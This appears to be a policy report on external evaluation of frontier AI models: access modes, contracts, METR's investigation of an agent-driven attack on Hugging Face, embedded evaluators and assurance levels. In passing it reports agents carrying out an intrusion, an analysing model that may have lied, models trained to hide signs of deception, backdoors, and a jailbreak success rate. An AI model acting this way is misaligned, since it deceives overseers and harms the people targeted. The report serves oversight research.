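California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved.

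The Act as signed doesn't require a company to admit outside evaluators or give them any particular access, and it doesn't limit what the company may do with their tests. A developer could comply by reporting that an evaluator had a week with the model, without mentioning that its own staff had read every prompt. The Act protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act. An employee who reported that an executive had been reading an evaluator's prompts might not be protected, because reading them doesn't violate the Act.

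### Voluntary guidance and private contracts

Government institutes have also written guidance, but for evaluators rather than developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping benchmark questions, answers or both private to reduce the risk of contamination. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API can keep the questions from the public but not from the developer, whose servers receive them.

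The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do, mainly ones that others have already built. It leaves out red-teaming, propensity tests and most questions specific to agents. Evaluators doing that work often have more to lose if the developer reads their prompts, because the prompts can reveal a new way around the safeguards or what the evaluators suspect about the developer.

Evaluators whom the EU rules don't protect can ask for similar terms in a contract. They could start by copying the sentence from Appendix 3.5, but the contract should also settle what that sentence leaves open. It could state whether classifiers will run, who receives their alerts, how long caches last, and whether the developer may keep token counts. It could also require the developer to tell the evaluator whenever someone reads the evaluator's data. In return, the evaluator could promise to monitor its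 own tests and report an escaped agent at once, which would address the developer's most serious reason for watching.

The contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator bound by them might be unable to tell the public what was agreed, including whether the company could see its questions. ARC Prize avoids this problem by publishing its zero-retention requirement as a general policy before it tests anyone's model.

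## Which ways of giving access leave the evaluator most independent?

The access mode largely determines what a developer is able to do with an evaluator's test, though contracts and laws restrict how it may use the test. The table rates eight modes on the five parts of independence. The ratings are judgements and assume the terms evaluators usually get. A good contract could improve many of the ratings.

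| Access mode | Test stays secret? | Purpose stays secret? | Evaluator controls time and volume? | Evaluator knows which model answers? | Evaluator can publish freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public API | No: the developer may store the text | Partly: an unnamed account can hide who is asking | Partly: no closing date, but standard limits | Partly: the public version, unless the developer recognises the tester | Yes: nobody has to approve |
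| Pre-release API with logging | No: the developer stores the text under the evaluator's name | No: the developer knows who is asking and can read what | No: the developer sets dates and limits | Partly: often an early checkpoint, taken on trust | Partly: the contract may require approval |
| API with zero retention | Partly: outsiders can't check the deletion | Partly: labels and token counts remain | Partly: the developer still sets the limits | Partly: taken on trust | Partly: depends on the contract |
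| Another company's cloud | Partly: the cloud company has the text | Partly: the developer may get alerts | Partly: the cloud company sets limits | Partly: two companies to trust | Yes: same as any customer |
| On-site work on the developer's machines | No: the developer can record its own devices | No: requests and interviews reveal it | No: the developer sets the length of the visit | Partly: records identify it, but the developer supplies them | Partly: the developer can usually redact |
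| Embedded evaluators | No: they work in the developer's systems | Partly: one request among many | Partly: months of access, which the developer can end | Yes, if they can search internal systems | Partly: varies by agreement |
| Government facility | Yes: officials control the machines | Partly: the developer knows which agency asked | Partly: the agency sets the pace once it has the model | Yes, for the copy it holds | Partly: the agency may classify the results |
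| Evaluator-hosted weights | Yes: nothing reaches the developer | Yes: nothing reaches the developer | Yes, within its own budget | Yes, for the weights | Yes |

Only evaluators that host the weights themselves get all five, and developers of closed models rarely let them do so. Secure enclaves could come close, but outside evaluators have used them on a secret model only in small pilots.

### Ratings that may look odd

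The ordinary public API leaves evaluators more independent than negotiated early access does. A paying customer can test without a deadline and publish without anyone's approval. An evaluator with pre-release access works under its own name, on dates the developer sets, and may need written approval for its report. It accepts these terms because testing can affect a release only if it finishes beforehand. It usually still chooses its own methods. OpenAI, for example, describes its outside lab assessments as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods.

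Another company's cloud is not a neutral place to run tests, because Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. All three also train their own models, so a secret benchmark could be as useful to them as to the developer. The developer can also change the terms, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it required Amazon's customers to share the prompts they send to its newest models.

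Testing in a government facility protects a test well, but the public may never see the results. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, test a Claude model in a top-secret environment to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic staff without clearance couldn't have read classified questions. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. So the evaluator decided what the developer learned, which is rare. But outsiders can't check the results, and a government might have its own reasons to keep quiet about a dangerous ability.

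### What on-site work adds and what it exposes

An on-site evaluator can see things that no API returns, such as models the company never releases, records of agents working inside the company, and the staff who ran them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so outsiders couldn't have found the behaviour by testing OpenAI's public products.

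In return, the evaluator may have to work on the developer's devices and network. In the invented 500-question test, the developer can see the questions sent through an API, but the answer key, marking guide and analysis scripts stay on the evaluator's own computer. If the evaluator ran the same test on a laptop issued by the developer, the developer could in principle copy all of these, along with rejected questions and draft conclusions, and record the screen. On-site access is therefore a poor way to run a held-out test, though it is good for reading documents.

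An evaluator can limit what the developer sees by keeping its secret questions off the developer's devices and discussing its suspicions elsewhere. It might also want to use its own laptop, but the developer can reasonably object that the laptop could be used to take trade secrets out of the building.

Requests for records also reveal what the evaluator suspects. An evaluator interested in one week in June could ask for the whole quarter's monitoring records, so the company would have to guess among 13 weeks. This takes less work than sending decoy questions to a model, because the evaluator doesn't have to read the other 12 weeks. But the company has to gather the extra records and may object to the work.

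Some reviewers run no new tests. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR could also draw on time-horizon tests it had run earlier for other reasons. A reviewer who runs no new tests has no questions to leak but depends on the company for most of the evidence.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

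The most detailed public account of on-site work is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. The report describes what OpenAI gave them and on what terms.

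On the first two visits, METR's team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in a draft report that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, some of which it already had. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and it spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts included the models' unedited reasoning.

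OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, reading the whole set once would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the third. On a two-day visit, the rate limit therefore determines how many different questions an investigator can ask about the whole set.

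METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for data. To check whether the transcripts were complete, it picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, about ten would have had no match. METR concluded that the agents it had transcripts for were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message traffic. The check was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages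 and the transcripts, so it wouldn't have revealed an agent that someone had removed from both, though there is no sign that anyone did this.

METR had one useful source outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, which matched METR's reading of the transcripts.

The team could not read so much text in six days, so it gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This created two problems for independence. First, the prompts describing what METR was looking for went to OpenAI's model. Second, Sol was one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. METR could have avoided both problems by running an open-weight model on its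 own machines, but only if OpenAI had let the transcripts leave its control.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

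METR also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. No rule about logging or redaction would remove this pressure.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have more access than it got, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR could not query the main model in the attack, which OpenAI says it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. But the investigation still produced far better evidence about the agents than an API test could have, and METR got the fuller data set by pointing out what was missing.

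### Embedded evaluators from September to December

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in embedded evaluators. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

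Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has an interest in preserving the partnership.

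METR's placement, announced on 15 October, gives the evaluator much more independence. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those its own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

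METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. This is a clear improvement on METR's terms at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could remove almost anything that wasn't public.

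METR was the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers when the company announced the placement. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

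Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a developer they assess or depend on it financially. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Working without developers' money protects evaluators' independence, but it leaves them reliant on donors and limits how many people they can place inside several companies at once.

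OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear matters because an embedded evaluator learns a lot from conversations. To speak freely, employees need written permission to talk to evaluators and a clear list of what they can't discuss.

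On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than that. Employee-level access matters for independence because it lets assessors come across things nobody had planned to show them, instead of seeing only what a defined task requires.

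Neither company appears to have published terms on who can end the access. Since both arrangements are voluntary, the developer presumably can. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, because their access comes from the law. METR's best protection is its right to publish. If Anthropic ended the placement early, METR could probably tell the public, and the company would have to explain why.

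Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on whether they hold. Secrecy matters less here because the developer already knows what it has claimed. A developer that knows which claim is under review can still prepare its evidence, so the evaluator should choose which records to see.

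### When the evaluator holds the weights

A developer that publishes its weights can't see the tests that other people run on them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models. It ran DeepSeek's published weights itself instead of using the company's API, so DeepSeek had no log of the prompts and no control over the dates or the report. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

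CAISI used some private benchmarks. The American models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, so CAISI presumably sent its questions for them to servers it didn't control. In a comparison like this, the developers of closed models may receive the secret questions while the developer of the open model doesn't.

An evaluator independent of the developer can still be biased. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and Howard Lutnick, then commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Open weights offer some protection against bias because other researchers can run the same model and repeat any test whose questions are public. For a closed model, they would need the developer's help to be sure of getting the same version.

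An evaluator that works without the developer's cooperation loses several things:

- Early access. The evaluator usually starts after the weights are public, when nobody can recall them.
- Advice on the best harness and settings for the model.
- Background information, such as the training data, the results of internal tests and known faults.
- Knowledge of the developer's own service. Its app may add instructions and filters that the bare weights don't have, so the results may not apply to it.
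- Free computing. The evaluator has to rent or buy enough processors to run the model.

An evaluator can examine and change an open model's internals without permission. Charnock and colleagues note that such white-box access has proved most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour in open models. In January 2026 they found that outside evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed models. The models inspected most thoroughly are therefore often not the most capable.

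### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two papers from January 2026 give evaluators and developers shared terms for how much access a test had, but the two sets of terms measure different things. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what the developer gives the evaluator, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
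|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, several checkpoints, a version without refusal training, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics covered in training, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, classifier responses | How the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
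| AL3 | Internal signals and full control over further training, direct access to classifiers | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Under the Code of Practice, companies should give "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to these three standards. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in capability and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They say AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. Even AL1 is demanding by recent standards, since most testing windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed were shorter than 20 business days.

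They also warn that one kind of access can't replace another. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, is hard to find from a model's answers alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead ranks how confident an outsider can be in an auditor's conclusions. It covers the whole company as well as its models. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, which relies heavily on what the company says, to AAL-4, where the conclusions should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

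| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internal signals, company records, interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
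| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, the right to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that the system's designers don't know | Several million dollars a year |

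*Frontier AI Auditing* stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain. It considers AAL-1 achievable now and sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of its many authors work for evaluators that could do such audits, though the paper states that not every author endorses every claim.

The rules on auditors' independence become stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires the usual disclosure of conflicts of interest, and AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would fail that requirement, however much access Accenture had.

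Real arrangements don't fit neatly into one level. At OpenAI in August, METR got detailed records of an incident, which the scale lists only at AAL-2 and above, but it had six days, while even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. METR's placement at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2 and could run long enough to resemble AAL-3. But an AAL-3 auditor can examine any area of concern, and Anthropic keeps some subjects off limits.

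### Depth and secrecy are separate

Neither scale measures whether the developer can read the evaluator's test, and any combination of depth and secrecy is possible.

| | Developer can read the test | Developer can't read the test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator gets only the model's answers | Ordinary API | Secure enclave that returns only answers |
| Evaluator sees inside the model or the company | On-site and embedded work | Evaluator-hosted weights, which show the model but not the company |

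When a test runs on the developer's servers, deeper access can make it less secret. Suppose an evaluator is testing whether further training would bring out a model's hidden ability to design toxins. At AL1, the developer receives the evaluator's questions. At AL2, the evaluator also uploads the examples it trains the model on, which may be more sensitive than the questions and reveal its method. At AL3, it might upload code that searches the model's internal signals for signs of deception, and the developer could learn which signs the evaluator relies on. A developer that wanted to hide the deception could then train the model not to show those signs.

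Evaluators should therefore negotiate the depth of their access to the model separately from the secrecy of their tests. An evaluator that asks only for "more access" may get deeper access to the model but also reveal more of its own work to the developer.

### Combinations of access

Evaluators can cover more of the five parts of independence by using several modes for the same investigation.

An on-site document review goes well with unannounced API tests, because the tests show what the public gets and the documents show what the company knew. Suppose the developer's documents say that its released model answers 62 per cent of 400 questions about cyberattacks. A colleague outside puts 400 comparable questions to the public model through an unnamed account, and it gets 50 per cent right. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. The on-site reviewers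 can then find out whether the cause is a safeguard, a better harness or a different model. The evaluator should run the API tests first, because its requests for documents would reveal which subject the company should prepare for. The developer still receives the test questions, so the evaluator should use ones it can do without in later tests.

An embedded evaluator could help protect other evaluators' API tests by checking the deletion settings and the record of who had opened stored text. It could do most of this from the access records, without seeing the questions. A small non-profit would then have more than the developer's word that nobody had read its questions. But an evaluator's API traffic is customer data, which Anthropic's agreement with METR puts off limits, so the non-profit would have to consent and Anthropic would have to make an exception.

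An evaluator can also develop its prompts on an open-weight model, run on its own machines, and then test the closed model once. In the invented 500-question test, the evaluator tried five prompts on 400 questions before its final run. If it did that work on the open-weight model, the closed model's developer would receive 100 questions instead of 500, in 1,000 requests instead of 3,000. But the prompt that suits the open model may not suit the closed one, so the closed model's score could be too low. To reduce that risk, the evaluator could tune the prompt a little more on the closed model, using low-value questions.

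An evaluator can test a model both before and after release. It runs half its questions on the pre-release model, under zero retention if the developer agrees, and saves the other half for the public version. The early results can influence the release, and the later ones show whether the public got a similar model, provided the two halves are equally hard. The later results may also be easier to publish, because approval rules can be looser for released models.
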